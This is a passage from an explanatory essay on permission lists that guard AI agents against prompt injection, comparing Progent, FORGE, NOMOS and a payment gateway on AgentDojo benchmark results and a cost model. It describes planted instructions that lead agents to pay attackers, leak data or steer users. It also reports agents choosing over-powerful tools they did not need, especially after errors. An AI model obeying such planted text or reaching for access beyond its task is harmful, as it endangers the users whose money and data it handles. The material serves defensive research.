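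A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from a stranger. It can then propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. A logic solver checks this. Any other change is an expansion, and someone has to approve it.

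Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to do whatever the packaging firm's latest email requests. The first policy allows only a search for that email. If the firm asks how many boxes the shop ordered, the policy must be expanded to let the agent read the order book. A planted request to use the refund tool would also require an expansion. The solver classifies both as expansions but can't determine which is legitimate.

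On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues report that the completion rate fell from 79.4% without Progent to 76.3% with it. GPT-4o's undefended attack success rate was higher here than in Palumbo and colleagues' test, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% attack success rate while automatically approving every expansion. When they left the first policy unchanged throughout, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the list written before the agent started reading. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Ordinary users would probably do worse, since the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. They would have few decisions to make, though, because only 6% of the policy updates were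 expansions.

Progent did less well in Yu and colleagues' own test with Gemma on the banking tasks. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and completion fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks involved two tasks. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month", and in the other, the user pointed to a file containing the bill. Neither request gave the payee's account number, so a policy written from the request couldn't restrict payments to that account. The farm shop could avoid this problem by requiring each payment to match an approved invoice.

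### Checking where an argument came from

FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, records which messages and tool results could have influenced each call. Its rules can then block an email to an address that came from a stranger's message and allow one to an address the user supplied.

Some requests don't name their target. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies that file from the file listing and blocks the deletion of any other. Palumbo and colleagues wrote these rules as denials, so their results show the effect of finer conditions rather than of default deny.

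| Defence, with GPT-4o | Attack success rate | Attacks that took effect | Completion, no attack | Completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 25.2% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
| Tool filter | 4.2% | 4.2% | 72.4% | 63.5% |
| FORGE, rules on each argument | 1.7% | 0.8% | 57.3% | 49.4% |
| FORGE, labels on everything the agent has read | 1.5% | 1.0% | 32.2% | 31.0% |

The third column leaves out attacks that AgentDojo counts as successful even though FORGE blocked every call they needed. Some of the remaining attacks needed no call, so a permission list couldn't stop them. For example, a planted instruction could make the agent recommend the attacker's hotel to the user.

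Compared with the tool filter, the rules on arguments stopped about 32 more attacks out of 949 but completed about 15 fewer tasks out of 97. The label-based policy completed far fewer because it blocked consequential calls once the agent had read untrusted text, even if the user had supplied every argument. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports a smaller drop from rules on combinations of calls, which lowered AgentDojo completion by 8.6 points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

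Repeating the user's request to the model after each set of tool results also helped. With no other defence, it cut attack success from 25.2% to 14.1% and raised completion from 79.0% to 83.7%. With FORGE's rules on arguments, it raised completion from 57.3% to 62.5%. An operator has little reason not to do this, whatever list the host enforces.

### Why the cost varies so much

NOMOS turns a written policy into rules the host can check without asking a model. For AgentDojo's banking setting, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy that lets the agent pay only accounts the user named or has paid before. The agent may set a new password only if the user supplied it, and may change only what the user asked it to. The team wrote similar policies for the other three AgentDojo settings and tested all four with Gemma.

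| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, NOMOS | Completion, no defence | Completion, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

In Slack, the agent finished three of 21 tasks, down from 19. According to Yu and colleagues, the size of the drop depends on how often a legitimate task involves a person, file or web address that the agent finds by reading. If the farm shop's owner asks the agent to thank everyone who left a good review, a rule that permits messages only to people the owner named would block every message, because the owner hasn't named any of the reviewers.

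The banking figures are probably too favourable. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues supplied them. They revised the banking policy once, after seeing that an early version blocked ordinary tasks.

The count of zero successful banking attacks also leaves out some payments the user never wanted. In 8 of 288 cases, the agent responded to a planted instruction by paying someone the user had paid before. AgentDojo didn't count these as successful attacks because the money didn't go where the attacker intended. With a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, such payments occurred in 11 of 140 cases and moved $41,250 of simulated money.

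Finer rules are also easy to get wrong. Yu and colleagues had a model turn an airline's and a shop's policies into rules. One clause required authenticating the customer before any action, and the resulting rule blocked every tool until that was done, including the two tools that authenticate customers. Without NOMOS's automatic checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not have worked.

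Another faulty rule left the agent almost unprotected. It was supposed to block messages to unknown recipients, but it never blocked anything because it checked for an argument called "recipient" and the email tool's argument was called "recipients". Five of the six links between rules and tools in that workspace policy had no effect, and attack success was 7.7%, about the same as with no defence. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of failure, which can go unnoticed. In an allowlist, the same mistake would have blocked all email.

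Blocking calls can increase task completion. Both research teams also used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests under a company's written policy. It has no attacker, but breaking the policy, for example by cancelling an ineligible booking, often causes the agent to fail the task. FORGE raised average completion on the airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini's completion rate fell slightly. When FORGE refused a call that broke the rules, the agent had a chance to do the task properly.

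### How much of the gain comes from default deny

Three of these tests used allowlists that contained only tool or function names: the tool filter with GPT-4o, the tool filter with Gemma, and Alhindi's near-perfect list. The lists cut successful attacks by roughly 75% to 85%, and task completion when there was no attack fell by 7 to 21 percentage points. The two tool-filter results are fairly persuasive because the researchers were promoting other systems and had no reason to make the filter look good.

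Conditions on arguments had fewer attacks left to stop, but those attacks may matter most. AgentDojo uses the same attacks for every task in a setting, whether or not the task's tools could carry them out. An attacker who knew that the farm shop's agent pays bills would ask for a payment, which a list of tool names would not prevent. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how well lists of names would protect against someone who had studied the shop.

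None of these studies tests an allowlist and a denylist on the same tasks, so any comparison is indirect. An undefended agent in AgentDojo is like one with an empty denylist, and even a short denylist might stop some of the same attacks. The stronger evidence against denylists is Chen and Lin's finding that most real ones have gaps.

FORGE's denials let fewer attacks through than the tool filter's allowlist did. This doesn't contradict Chen and Lin, because AgentDojo has a fixed set of tools, and the operator can label each consequential one by what it does, such as deleting a file or changing a password. It is much harder to label everything an agent could do with a shell. For a small, known set of tools, careful denials can be more secure than a crude allowlist.

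### When a list is worth its cost

Whether a list is worthwhile depends on how often the agent meets an attack. Let a be the share of tasks that come with an attack, V the value of a finished task and H the cost of a successful attack. If the agent completes a share c of tasks without an attack and c′ under attack, and a share s of attacks succeed, then the average value of a task is

(1 − a) × c × V + a × (c′ × V − s × H)

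Suppose a finished task saves the farm shop 5 dollars and a successful attack costs it 10,000 dollars. Based on the GPT-4o results and counting only attacks that took effect, the tool filter is better than no defence if more than about 1 task in 6,400 comes with an attack. FORGE's rules on arguments are better than the tool filter only if more than about 1 task in 450 does.

If the agent handles 30 tasks a day, the first threshold is about one attack every seven months and the second is one every 15 days. A shop that lists its email address on its website might well receive planted messages more than twice a year, but it is harder to predict whether it would receive one every 15 days.

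If each finished task were worth 50 dollars instead of 5, the thresholds would rise to about 1 in 640 and 1 in 45. An operator can also apply the stricter rules only where they matter. The shop could use argument rules for payments, where H is large, and a simple list of allowed tools for drafting replies.

### Stronger models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are old models, and newer ones are often better at ignoring planted instructions. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 followed only 6.8% of attacks without any defence and 0.5% with Progent.

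Kodathala tested two models from 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 attack cases for each model and defence. Without a defence, no attack succeeded against either model. Kodathala's gateway, which allowed payments only to known payees, reduced task completion without an attack from 100% to 80% for both models because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. If one payment accounts for 20 percentage points, the test included only about five tasks.

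In this test, the strict list stopped some work and couldn't lower the attack success rate, which was already zero. But a true rate of about 14% could still produce no successes in 20 attempts. The two models also made seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and password changes, and the gateway blocked them all.

An agent that resists an attack may still fail to complete the user's task. Under attack, Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks, with or without the gateway. Gemini 3 Flash completed 60% without the gateway and 40% with it.

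The better an agent resists attacks, the more common attacks must be for a tool list to be worthwhile. Suppose only 1% of attacks succeed against the farm shop's agent, and a list stops them all but blocks as much ordinary work as the tool filter did with GPT-4o. The list would be worthwhile if more than about 1 task in 300 came with an attack, compared with 1 in 6,400 for GPT-4o. A stronger model might also write better lists and find more ways to finish a task within them, which would lower the threshold.

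An operator can't assume that every recent model resists attacks. Kodathala also gave 15 models eight scenarios adapted from attacks on real agents, and ran each scenario five times. Fable 5 never made a dangerous call. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made a dangerous call in at least one of the five runs for four of the eight scenarios. The gateway blocked all of these calls, but that was guaranteed because its policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the test treated the caller as someone else.

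Whether a model resists a malicious instruction can also depend on how much text it is reading. In another of Kodathala's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro ignored an instruction to leak data when it was in a log of about 500 tokens, but tried to follow the same instruction in all three longer logs, which ranged from 4,000 to 48,000 tokens. A check on the call itself gives the same result regardless of the log's length.

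### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

A short list can also help when nobody is attacking. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use powerful tools for jobs that don't need them. In one example, a user asks about an appointment, and the agent can use either a tool that only reads the calendar or one that can also open the user's email and files.

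The researchers created 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three powerful ones. Any one of the six could complete the task. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop.

Six of the 11 models chose a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all below 10%.

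GPT-5.2 rarely started with a powerful tool, but it turned to one more often after errors. It chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, in another 13 after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two. An agent that starts with the right tool may therefore switch to a riskier one because of a brief network fault.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its unnecessary use of powerful tools. For Qwen2.5-7B, such training cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models to prefer narrow tools helped less once those tools had failed. Training aimed directly at this overuse worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

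An allowlist that leaves out the powerful tools would bring the agent's use of them to zero, whichever tools the model tends to choose. In these scenarios it would hinder the agent little, because the narrow tools could do every job and their faults were temporary. Real tools can stay broken for longer. If the farm shop's order-lookup tool fails for a whole morning, an agent with no other access to the order book can't answer customers, and the owner has to look up the orders or give it a broader tool until the fault is fixed.
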